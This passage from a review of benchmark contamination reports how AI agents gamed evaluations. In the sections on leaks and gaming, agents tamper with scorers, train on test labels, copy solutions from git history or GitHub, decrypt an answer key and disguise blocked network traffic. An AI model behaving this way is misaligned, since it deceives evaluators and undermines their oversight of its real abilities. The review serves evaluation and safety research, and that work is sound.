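Most comparisons of tasks built from papers published before and after a model's training cutoff have found little or no advantage for the older material. For FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues grouped 40 rediscovery tasks by difficulty and date. The agent with GPT-5 scored 61.8 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 61.6 on later ones. It did better on the older tasks of medium difficulty (38.6 against 31.7) and worse on the older hard ones (18.2 against 22.5). These results show no consistent advantage for older papers, but the error margins are as wide as 23 points, so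 the comparison could easily miss a large effect.

*Matter-of-Fact* (2025), which tests whether models can judge the feasibility of claims from materials-science papers, reports nearly identical accuracy before and after the training cutoff. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of research ideas, scores did not depend on how long after a model's cutoff the source paper appeared. The team considers memorisation ruled out, but nearly all the source papers came out after the cutoffs of nearly all the models, so there was little memorisation to detect.

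The way questions are written can also explain why scores don't fall after a model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) compares two kinds of question about the same papers. Scores mostly fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the text, but not on multi-step questions written by a language model. The models had apparently absorbed something from the older papers that only the fill-in-the-blank questions revealed.

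A higher score on older tasks doesn't by itself show that a model remembers the answers. *CTFusion* (2026) compares an older public set of computer-security puzzles with puzzles from live competitions. Most agents succeeded more than twice as often on the older set, but the two sets also differ in difficulty. The team says it can't separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty, and calls the result suggestive.

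### Recognising a paper and remembering its answer

Another approach is to show a model the task and ask which paper it comes from. This test is unreliable because a model may remember something useful without being able to name the source, and naming the source doesn't necessarily mean it remembers the answer.

*EconCausal* (2025) gave 19 models short descriptions of 68 economics and finance studies and asked for each study's title, one of its authors and the journal. Closed models got all three right 22.7% of the time on average, and open models 0.6%. But whether a model could identify a study was not reliably related to whether it answered questions about the findings correctly. *EconCausal* also notes that a model might recall a finding without being able to name its source.

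*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated versions of real laboratories, reports similar results for newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.3 on the nine tasks whose source it could name and 43.2 on the 22 it didn't recognise. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.0 on the 16 tasks whose source it named and 58.7 on the other 15, and it recalled a source's conclusion only once. These groups are small, and the tasks built from recognisable papers may have been harder.

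Models seem to recall specific results much less often than they recognise papers. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 papers. The model claimed to remember 14, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the original. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study on predicting whether conferences accept papers, found that GPT-5.5 recognised many of the papers but could not recall the decisions.

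To guard against both copied and remembered numbers, Ye and colleagues masked the answers in ReplicationBench's manuscripts, removed the figures, and had models answer without doing any computation. They estimated memorisation at below 9%, though they don't treat this as a strict upper limit.

These results are fairly reassuring for benchmarks scored on particular numbers. On NatureBench, however, remembering a paper's idea could also help a model, even if it had forgotten every number. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of algorithm design based on 180 papers, comes closer to testing whether models remember ideas. Models received only a paper's title and had to describe its problem and algorithm. A judge with the full paper then looked for details that the models could not have guessed. Claude Fable 5 supplied such details for 103 papers (57.2%).

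This shows that a strong model can know the methods in a large share of a benchmark's source papers, but not that it would recall them during a task that hides the title. FrontierOR cautions that a positive result doesn't prove the model used its memory, and that a task may still have leaked even if the result is negative.

### Disguised and altered tasks

Researchers can also change a task so that memory becomes less useful, and see whether the score falls. In 2024, Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions in their benchmark to hide where they came from. An agent using GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones. They also measured how familiar the model was with each competition, using the probability it gave to the words of the competition page and the most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation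 between familiarity and performance.

The null results for GPT-4o are good, but it rarely wins a medal, so it has few successes that memory could explain. The disguise also left the data unchanged, so the model might still have recognised a competition. Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models.

In a newer check covering 30 of the same competitions, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared an agent's programs with 1,350 human solutions and flagged none of the 924,750 pairs as copies. This makes copied code unlikely, but the agent could still have borrowed a winning idea and written its own program.

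NatureBench's descriptions are already disguised, so its team could run the test in reverse by adding the paper's title in half of the runs. Comparing the same task with and without the title would be much more sensitive than comparing tasks from different years. If the title turned ten failures into matches and two matches into failures across the 90 tasks, the match rate would rise by only nine points, but the difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). Outcomes also vary by chance from run to run, so the team would need several runs of each version.

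A stricter test changes the correct answer but not the task description. The TwinLab-Bench team keeps the task's text and materials the same but changes the laboratory's hidden state to another one documented in the literature. An agent that answers by recalling the original finding will then be wrong. This is possible because the laboratory is simulated. NatureBench uses real measurements, so its team can't change the correct answer to a question such as which genes cause cancer.

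Changing a task can make it harder, so a lower score isn't always due to memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on 89 software tasks before and after small changes to their requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have adapted too closely to familiar tasks, but some of the altered tasks may also be harder.

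### Verbatim recall and the withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

The strongest evidence that a model saw test material in training is that it can reproduce the material word for word. A long exact match is hard to explain any other way, provided the prompt didn't reveal the text. Failure to reproduce the material is much weaker evidence that the model never saw it, because a different prompt might have worked and a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

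In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its set of 500 real software bugs, citing evidence that models remembered answers from training. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over as many as 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 was given the correct repair, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models it questioned reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

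GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the task description never clearly asked for. The model's reasoning included information about this setting from a later version of the software. An agent working only from the description would have had little reason to add the setting, so memory helped partly because the test was badly designed.

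OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it during training. The published evidence shows that exposure happened and sometimes helped, but does not establish how many tasks were contaminated or how many points they added. The other main objection to the benchmark was that many of its tests rejected correct repairs.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder cases of recall. It later reported that the best pass rate on the public part of that benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because about 30% of the tasks were broken.

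*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* estimates how much leaked items add to scores. Its team let four base models keep writing after they answered a test question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When the team marked every leaked item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them.

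None of these tests came from scientific papers. Copies of popular software and old test questions are all over the internet, while the code behind a specialist biology paper may exist in one place. Recall is therefore likely to be weaker for NatureBench's source papers. But the benchmark is now public, and *NatureBench* describes a long-term plan to turn the same kind of environment into training data for agents. Later models could learn from the tasks even if the papers were never in their training data.

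### When remembering counts as competence

Remembering which methods suit which problems, and applying them well, is arguably part of the ability a benchmark should measure. Human researchers also draw on the literature, and a chemist who uses a published method is not considered to be cheating. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand papers, makes the related argument that having seen a paper is not the same as understanding it, for a model or for a person.

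For practical claims, it mostly doesn't matter whether the agent worked out a method or remembered it. Someone who wants good predictions on a well-studied problem can benefit either way, as long as the knowledge carries over to their own problem. It helps on new data to know that graph networks suit biological networks, but not to know which settings worked best on one paper's test set.

The argument fails when the claim is that an agent can discover methods. An agent that retrieves the published solution shows that it can recognise and implement that solution, but not that it could have found it. NatureBench's central claim is therefore weaker if the agent remembers the source paper or later work on the same problem.

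An agent that reports a number it remembers from a paper has not checked the paper, so its score is not evidence that it can check published results. Memory also affects comparisons between models, since a newer model may score higher only because it was trained on more of the relevant papers. A score that comes from remembered test labels also doesn't show how well an agent will work on a user's own data, because the agent won't have seen labels for that data.

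### Fresh and private papers

The obvious remedy is to use papers published after the models were trained. *BioStudyBench* (2026) takes its biomedical tasks from papers first published between July and September 2026, after the latest stated training cutoff of any model it tests. Its team also blocks access to the source papers during the run. The paper still acknowledges that the dates don't rule out earlier exposure. The agents work with public datasets, which may be much older than the papers.

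Fresh papers are also scarce. NatureBench got 34 tasks from 2025 papers, so a three-month window would produce only eight or nine. With that few, the standard error of a match rate near one half would be about 17 percentage points. The tasks would stay fresh only until the next generation of models, and the team would have to repeat its expensive audits for each new set.

Benchmark makers can instead keep older papers and drop the ones that models remember. *Priced Guidance* (2026), a study of research ideas, gave each model a paper's title and scored its summary of the contents from 0 to 100. It excluded every paper on which any model scored 80 or more. The FrontierOR team recalculated its results after removing every task flagged for at least one model, which left 74 of the 180 tasks. Excluding papers makes a benchmark smaller and shifts it towards obscure ones, and a new model can require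 another round of exclusions.

Benchmark tasks stay useful for longer if they are kept private. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write and keep unpublished, although it calls this approach resource-intensive. For a paper-based benchmark, this would mean finding researchers willing to share finished work before publication, as Kirgis and colleagues did for two papers. Such papers might not have been peer reviewed, so the target result would be less certain.

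Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to check. Ganhotra criticises AI companies for advertising scores on internal tests that no outsider can examine. Losing outside checks would be serious for tests built from papers, since NatureBench's own audit removed a third of the tasks that reached the audit stage. An independent group could hold the tasks and let outside reviewers inspect them under confidentiality, but every model developer would have to trust that group, and someone would have to fund it.

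## Answers the agent can find or read off during the test

Keeping a paper private protects a benchmark from both web searches and the model's memory. Most paper-based benchmarks use published papers, though, so an agent may find the answer during the test even if its model remembers nothing about the source. The answer may be on the open web, in a file the benchmark makers left in the agent's working environment, or in the task's inputs.

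The answers to NatureBench's cancer-gene task could have leaked in several ways. Someone could have mistakenly left a file of test labels where the agent could find it. An agent with a web browser could have looked up the genes that Su and colleagues' method identified. And if one of the 64 numbers describing each gene had come from a database of known cancer genes, the agent could have found the answer in its inputs without knowing anything was wrong.

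### The open web

An agent that searches the web can find a page with both the test question and its answer, and copy the answer instead of working it out. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested search agents on three popular question sets, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset itself, with the correct answers, on HuggingFace, a website where researchers share datasets and models. The agents often said in their reasoning that they had found the question and answer there.

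When Han and colleagues blocked HuggingFace, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on a whole benchmark is 0.03 × 15, or about half a point. This barely affects an estimate of what an agent can do, but they point out that a one-point difference on Humanity's Last Exam can change the ranking. The true effect may be larger, because their further experiments suggest that HuggingFace isn't the only source of leaked answers.

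Agents also look up answers when their tasks are longer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* inspected logs from four benchmarks with the help of a language model, and found many agents searching the benchmark's HuggingFace dataset for a task's answer instead of solving the task.

Some benchmarks, such as BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, have encrypted answers so that an ordinary search won't reveal them. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a short machine-written incident summary, Claude Opus 4.6 realised it was being tested, worked out which test it was taking, and decrypted the answers. The encryption was enough to stop an agent from stumbling on an answer, but it couldn't stop one that recognised the test and could write a program to decode the file.

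Anthropic later corrected the model's BrowseComp scores. In the multi-agent setup, an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions, not necessarily all obtained by decryption. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 solutions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were still correct after a rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

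These corrections are small, but the case casts doubt on a safeguard that paper-based benchmarks also use. NatureBench hides the source paper's identity, but its own paper and leaderboard are now public, so an agent with web access might recognise the format, find the benchmark online and trace the task to its source.

PaperBench gives agents access to the web, partly because they need to download software packages and datasets. For each paper, Starace and colleagues listed forbidden sources, which included the authors' own code and any other reproductions available online. The rules banned these sources, but agents could still open them. After each run, a program searched the log for the forbidden addresses, and a person reviewed any matches. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of their 646 runs (1.5%) and set their scores to 0.

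If those ten runs would otherwise have averaged 20%, disqualifying them lowered the overall average by only about 0.3 points. The use of forbidden sources that the check could detect therefore probably had little effect on the 2025 results. The check could not detect a copy of the code at an address not on the list. Many of the agents gave up early, and more persistent ones might search more widely.

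### Files left in the working environment

The best measurements of this kind of leak come from software benchmarks. Their makers, like those of paper-based benchmarks, take a finished piece of public work, remove the solution and ask an agent to reproduce it. In SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the agent gets a real software project as it was before its developers made a change, and has to write that change itself.

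The projects use Git, a system that stores every past version of the code. Returning the visible files to an earlier version leaves the later versions in the history. Unless the benchmark makers remove them, the agent can look up the original solution with a few commands.

Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a model at Poolside, an AI company, that searched the project history for the original solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Its training rewarded runs that passed the tests, so it also rewarded this shortcut. Over one weekend during training, the model's score rose 20% to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way.

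Adams and colleagues found the same fault in Multi-SWE-bench and in parts of two other benchmarks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes it in the official SWE-bench environments. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes leaks through the project history or web searches that affected all four of the agent benchmarks it used. The problem is therefore common to benchmarks built this way.

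The simplest fix is to delete the later history. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving the history to a hidden folder instead and giving the agent a new history with a single entry. The original stays in the container, so an agent that searched the whole disk might still find it. The Center also blocks GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, and warns that its fixes may not be complete.

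Besides leftover history, an environment's outputs and files can give away a solution. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit in which 60 environments returned some form of the reference answer to the agent, mostly through feedback, error messages or extra data attached to a tool's output. In one benchmark, the reply to each failed submission listed every hidden test by name and whether it had passed. Several other environments contained the hidden tests. A paper-based benchmark could leak in the same way if, for example, its evaluator crashed and printed the correct answers in the error message. In some CORE-Bench tasks, the answers were already in the files supplied to the agent.

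### How much the leaked solutions were worth

When benchmark makers remove a solution from the environment, agents may look for it elsewhere. After Poolside deleted the history, agents tried to copy the project from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives, another code-hosting site and the registries where programmers download finished packages. One agent tried to download a release of Astropy, an astronomy library, to read the function it was supposed to repair. Some of these attempts failed.

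*Avalon-M1* reports similar behaviour. In one audit after the history was removed, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. In another benchmark, 11 of the 19 runs with a perfect score relied on downloads from the network.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) show in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* how much such copying can raise a score. Before they closed the network, a leading model had copied the original solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it was credited with solving. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks again. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, although the model may have failed a few of them by chance the second time.

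SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, also had a large effect. Dan and colleagues report that once the leaks were blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Two runs under identical conditions should produce roughly equal numbers of changes each way, so chance can explain only a small part of the 186. The net loss of 171 passes would be about 23 percentage points if the model had attempted all 731 tasks. However, the repair also revised 102 tasks, which may explain some of the loss.

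An agent that copied a solution might still have been able to solve the task itself. About two-thirds of the 351 successes held up without GitHub, and so did 13 of the 22 flagged BrowseComp answers. Counting every contaminated run as a failure, as PaperBench does, discourages copying but can understate an agent's ability. Rerunning the task with the leaked solution blocked gives a better estimate, provided the agent doesn't find another copy.

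By late 2026, the strongest agents hardly needed these leaks on SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks and cut off the agents' web access, and Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. The model may have recalled some solutions from memory. Leaks could matter more on NatureBench. The best agent in June 2026 matched fewer than half of its published results, so leaked answers could turn many more failures into successes.

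### Inputs that contain the answer

Sometimes the task description reveals the answer. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found that for 37 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the solution appeared in the bug report or the online discussion about it. One instruction in SWE-Bench Pro named the function and the block of code to change. Dan and colleagues rewrote it to describe only how the program should behave.

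Their general rule was that the instruction must mention any behaviour that the hidden tests check, but not how the original developers implemented it. Applying this rule takes judgement, because a detailed instruction can look like a leak when it only tells the agent what it needs to know. An automated audit flagged tasks for various faults, and software engineers reviewed each flag. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, 26 of which had been flagged for giving away the solution.

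In tasks built from data, the equivalent fault is target leakage, in which the inputs include something that was calculated from the answer or recorded only after the answer was known. In the following invented task, an agent has to predict which compounds dissolve in water:

| Compound | Molecular weight | Polar groups | Solid left after the test (mg) | Dissolves? (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
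| A | 180 | 5 | 0 | yes |
| B | 178 | 0 | 48 | no |
| C | 342 | 8 | 0 | yes |
| D | 228 | 0 | 50 | no |
| E | 151 | 2 | 31 | no |
| F | 194 | 3 | 0 | yes |

Polar groups are parts of a molecule that attract water. An agent that predicts "yes" for every compound with at least two of them gets five of the six right, missing only E. An agent that predicts "yes" whenever no solid was left gets all six right, but it has only read off the result of the experiment. The fourth column would be empty for a compound that nobody has tested, so the second rule would be useless there.

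If the published method had used only the molecular weight and polar groups and had gotten five of six right, the second agent's relative gap would be (1 − 0.833) ÷ 0.833, or 0.20, which is enough to surpass the paper under NatureBench's thresholds.

This kind of leak is hard to detect from the agent's log because the agent may never write down a rule about leftover solid. It could train an ordinary model on all the columns, and the model would learn to rely on the fourth because that column predicts the answer perfectly. A validity judge that checks whether a trained model produced the predictions would find nothing wrong. Catching the leak requires checking where each column came from and whether it would be available for a new case.

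The scaffold can also supply information that the task was meant to withhold. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team used a ready-made scaffold with worked examples for the airline tasks in τ-bench. They found a data leak in the scaffold when they analyzed the logs, but only after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded the scaffold's results.

### NatureBench's information firewall

NatureBench's rule for withholding the original authors' files is part of what the team calls an information firewall. The pipeline applies one test from *NatureBench* to each file: "is this file needed to define the task no matter which method is used?" On the cancer-gene task, any method would need the biological networks and the training genes' labels. The agent shouldn't receive predictions from Su and colleagues' model, because no other method would need them.

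A language-model agent makes each decision after reading the paper, the code and the data together. A separate review then looks for files to remove because they may reveal the solution, and for missing files to restore because the task may be impossible without them.

The firewall rule doesn't protect against target leakage. In the invented solubility task, the column for leftover solid would belong to the raw data that every method receives, so it would pass. NatureBench also requires that the test inputs can be separated from the answers while keeping all the available features. Keeping every feature is fair to the agent if the original researchers used them all, but it also makes a column like this one more likely to stay in.

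After this separation, the answers go to the scoring service outside the agent's container. This is much safer than hiding them in a folder inside the container, because the agent can't access the files directly.

The first trial runs exposed further leaks, such as test inputs that unintentionally hinted at the answer, and the team dropped the tasks it couldn't repair. But *NatureBench* acknowledges that on "a few tasks" in the final set, the inputs are still inherently linked to the answers, so an agent might read off part of the answer.

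Some coupling between a task's inputs and its answer is unavoidable. If the task is to recover a clean signal from a noisy recording, the recording has to contain much of the answer. This is a problem only when it lets an agent skip the work the task was meant to require.

*NatureBench* considers the remaining risk acceptable because web search is off and the validity judge checks for recovered answers. The web ban doesn't reduce this risk, because the inputs are already in the container. The judge may catch an agent that writes out a formula for the answer, but it could easily miss a trained model that has learned the same formula. NatureBench's protection is therefore weaker against coupled inputs than against web search or leftover files.

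If "a few" is accurate, the effect on the headline figures is probably modest. If four tasks were affected and Claude Opus 4.7 surpassed the published result on all of them, excluding them would lower its match rate from 47.8% to 45.3% and its surpass rate from 17.8% to 14.0%. The team could remove most of the uncertainty by naming the affected tasks and reporting the scores without them.

### Blocking, filtering or recording web access

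Closing off the inputs and files as sources of answers barely affects the test's realism when benchmark makers can do it cleanly, because a real researcher wouldn't have the answers to an unsolved problem in a nearby folder. Closing off the web makes the test less realistic, because researchers constantly look up documentation, read related papers and download existing models.

In NatureBench's DNA-prediction task, GPT-5.5 trained its models from scratch and fell 14% short of a method pretrained on a large body of DNA. With web access, it could have looked for a pretrained model, as a researcher probably would. But it might have found the source paper's own model, which would be a leak because the benchmark is supposed to withhold it.

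Adams and colleagues argue against blocking the web altogether because searching for information is an important part of agents' work for users. Some tasks also need the network for data or online services. They found blocking GitHub awkward because their setup and grading software needed it to install packages, and agents had legitimate reasons to read those packages' code.

Dan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by changing the network settings during a run. The network is on during environment setup and grading, but while the agent works, it can reach only the language model that runs it. They also disable any search tools that operate outside the container. Disabling search tools alone is not enough if the agent can still download files from the command line. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the language model, and the system refused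 it.

Blocking all internet access can lead agents to take other shortcuts. In a few runs, agents that couldn't download a package made a fake version of it. Agents that follow the rules can also fail if a task turns out to need something from the web. NatureBench reduces this risk by installing common scientific libraries in advance.

Filtered access lets the agent use some of the web, either by blocking a list of forbidden sites or by allowing only a list of approved ones. A list of forbidden sites is easier to work with, but it can't cover every copy of an answer, as Poolside's agents showed when they moved on from GitHub. A list of approved sites is safer, but those sites may still contain the answer. HuggingFace hosts test datasets as well as useful models, and a package registry may hold a later version of the code the agent has to write. The filter could allow only packages and models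 released before the source paper, which would keep out most later solutions.

With recorded access, the agent can use the whole web, and the benchmark makers save a log of what it opens. This is closest to ordinary research, but someone has to read the logs and decide what counts as copying. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to reconstruct a program for drawing realistic images. It found a similar program on another programmer's website and used it as inspiration without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues are reluctant to call this cheating because relating a new problem to a solved one is a basic engineering skill.

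A clear rule makes these decisions easier. Adams and colleagues added an instruction not to use online solutions to the specific task or copy from other versions of the project. In early tests on a model particularly prone to copying, the instruction reduced copying but did not eliminate it. They also had language models review the logs, which worked well for known kinds of copying but could miss new ones.

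| Approach | Example | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blocking | The SWE-Bench Pro version by Dan and colleagues | Leaks through memory, files and inputs | The agent can't look anything up |
| Filtered access | GitHub blocking by the Center for AI Safety | Copies on sites that the filter allows | Keeping the list up to date; losing useful pages |
| Recorded access | PaperBench's log check, by Starace and colleagues | Copying that reviewers don't recognise | Reading the logs and judging unclear cases |

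Recorded access suits PaperBench fairly well. The agent already has the paper, so PaperBench mainly has to withhold existing code for the same work, which is usually in a few places. NatureBench has to withhold the paper's ideas, which may appear in preprints, reviews, talks and later papers. No list of forbidden pages could cover them all, and a log reviewer would struggle to tell whether a page had given the agent the crucial idea. Blocking the web entirely is therefore reasonable for NatureBench, but its scores apply to agents working without the web.

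The NatureBench team could estimate how this restriction affects scores by running some tasks with the web blocked and again with logged web access. If the scores were similar, blocking would matter little. If they were higher with the web, the team could use the logs to help determine whether the agents had benefited from documentation and general-purpose models or from the source paper and its successors.

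The conflict mostly disappears when the answer isn't online yet. Kirgis and colleagues could give their agents access to the open web because the two papers behind their research questions were not public. The agents could read everything the original researchers might have read without being able to look up the result.

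## Raising the score without doing the task

An agent can game a benchmark, raising its score without solving the problem, even if it cannot get the answer from memory, the web or the files. It might submit invented results, change the program that computes the score, or exploit a quirk in the test data. To recognise gaming in a run, someone has to decide what work the task required, and benchmark makers often do not state all of it.

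### The definition and its hard cases

A step in a run counts as gaming if it isn't part of the intended work and it raises the score, or would if it worked. The agent's intentions don't matter. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents have ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model to do well on a chosen test. The questions for one of these tests are stored online in a subset labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on that subset, apparently without realising that it contained the test questions, and this inflated its score.

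In most cases, it is enough to ask whether the gain would carry over to new data scored by an unmodified program, and whether the instructions allowed the step.

| Case | Does the gain carry over? | Do the instructions allow it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented predictions or results | No | No | Gaming |
| Altering the scorer | No | No | Gaming |
| Training on the test labels | Sometimes | No | Gaming |
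| A hand-written rule in place of a learned model | Often | Depends on the wording | Open, unless the task requires learning |
| An unexpected but sound method | Yes | Yes | Legitimate |

Training on test labels is hard to classify because it can produce a real improvement. In the flight-delay experiments by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, some agents trained their programs on a labelled file that the rules reserved for evaluation. Those programs reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 on a million hidden flights, while the best program that followed the rules reached 0.77. The file came from the same year as the hidden flights, so it was useful extra training data. Training on it was still gaming, because the task was to improve the program using the training file alone.

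The same step can be legitimate when the instructions give the file a different role. On NatureBench's cancer-gene task, Claude Opus 4.7 retrained its models on the validation labels, which the task had supplied for model development, and the judge accepted the run.

A hand-written rule is gaming if the task is to devise a learning method, but not if the task is to predict well. In the invented solubility example, the rule "yes if the compound has at least two polar groups" makes chemical sense and would work on untested compounds. NatureBench allows any method, yet its judge checks for rules used in place of learning. A scientist who found a formula that beat every trained model would probably consider the formula a better result.

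An unexpected method is legitimate if its gain is real and the instructions don't exclude it. One flight-delay agent trained a model to distinguish the evaluation flights from the training flights, using only their features. It then gave more weight to training flights that resembled the newer evaluation flights. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka call this case borderline but count it as compliant, because no evaluation label reached the predictive model.

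Benchmark instructions don't always make clear whether an action is cheating. PostTrainBench forbids training on test questions, but the judge's instructions allow an agent to look at them. Claude Opus 4.6 studied which questions its model got wrong and wrote new training examples to address those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, but an agent could reasonably have read the rule as a ban only on copying the questions. Gemini 3 Pro changed a setting in its trained model so that the evaluation script would use a different question format, and said so in its final message. Disclosing the change makes it much easier to review, but the score still isn't comparable with those of agents that kept the standard format.

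### Planted shortcuts and unlocked scorers

Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut that agents could ignore in each of BaitBench's three artificial tasks, to measure how often agents take it. One task has the same people or devices in the training and test data, and another is the coin-flip task with nothing to learn. In the third, each test item has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target value, so an agent can copy the value instead of predicting it. The agents couldn't edit the scorer. After each run, the researchers rescored the solution on hidden data without the shortcut.

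Seven agents each completed about 180 runs, half of them with a warning against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts. Two AI judges then decided whether each final solution relied on gaming:

| Agent | Gamed without the warning | Gamed with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
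| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi K2.5's low rate mostly reflects low effort. It recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, and its rate in the others was 46.8%.

The runs without the warning may not count as gaming, because their instructions were to optimise the public score and did not mention new people or devices. Predicting a person's next value from their earlier ones is sensible for existing patients or customers, and is gaming only if the method is supposed to work for new people. The 54.0% figure is more worrying because the warning removed most of this ambiguity. A further AI judge checked whether the agents were aware of the problem. For six of the seven agents, it found some awareness in at least 88% of the runs that both original judges had marked as gamed.

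The rates also depend on what the judges counted. They marked 82.5% of runs as gamed on the shared-people task and 72.5% on the near-copies task, but only 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Agents that compared models using the test labels on the coin-flip task had broken the instructions, but Prasad and colleagues told the judges to count this only if the final solution used the leak. A stricter definition would have given a much higher rate.

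*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied attacks on the evaluation itself. Agents edited the code for three ordinary machine-learning tasks: judging credit risk, classifying images and identifying the sentiment of sentences. The researchers recorded separately whether an agent altered the scorer and whether its training code read held-out test data. They ran each task with no protection, with the scorer locked, with the held-out data blocked during training, and with both protections.

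The protections were first tested against two kinds of scripted attack, scorer tampering and data leakage. With no protection, both kinds succeeded in all 120 runs for each of the two models. Locking the scorer stopped only the tampering, blocking access to the data stopped only the leakage, and combining the two protections stopped both attacks.

The researchers then let agents work without any instruction to cheat. The agents edited the scoring code in half of the runs and never read held-out data during training. The 50% figure is weak evidence about current frontier agents because the models were TinyLlama and a larger Qwen model, both run on a single graphics processor. The figure also pools two types of agent in equal numbers, so one type could have always edited the scorer and the other never.

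### Rates in ordinary evaluations

Agents also game tests that aren't designed to provoke gaming. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gives agents the text, code and data of 48 machine-learning papers and asks them to beat the published results. With a standard scaffold called Modular, auditors' checks flagged 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs. The rates for GPT-5 were 10.9% and 9.4%. With ARG, a scaffold that explores many solutions and backtracks from poor ones, the checks flagged no runs by either model.

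The ARG result covers about 576 runs, so chance can't explain the difference. But Moukpe and colleagues developed ARG, and they caution that they didn't test which of its features might matter. They also didn't measure how often their audit was wrong. The audit combines automatic checks of the code and training files with reviews by language models, and some of the checks could reject honest work. For example, on tasks that call for training, the audit rejects a submission without a saved model, even if the agent improved the result by changing how an existing model makes predictions.

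In PostTrainBench, an AI judge raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 in 84 runs, or 14%. Some agents put test questions directly into their training data, and in one case Opus 4.6 changed function names, which hid the copying. Opus 4.6 also had the highest score, and Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. Their results give only weak support for this, since the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags.

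METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found gaming in 7 of 164 attempts by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, METR reported that counting those attempts would have put o3 well beyond expert performance.

Government testers have found similar behaviour. NIST, the US standards institute, published the results of Hamin and Edelman's AI-assisted transcript search. On Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges, GPT-5 used solutions from the web three times, o3 did so once, and the other nine models never did. These cases are run-time leakage rather than gaming. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute tested five models on security tasks with explicit rules, and all five tried to get around the rules.

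| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Final solutions that use a planted shortcut | 21 to 76% of verdicts, by agent |
| Atinafu and Cohen | Edits to an unlocked scorer | 50% of runs |
| Moukpe and colleagues | Runs that failed an audit of code and logs | 0 to 47.9%, by model and scaffold |
| Rank and colleagues | Training on test data | 12 of 84 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 |
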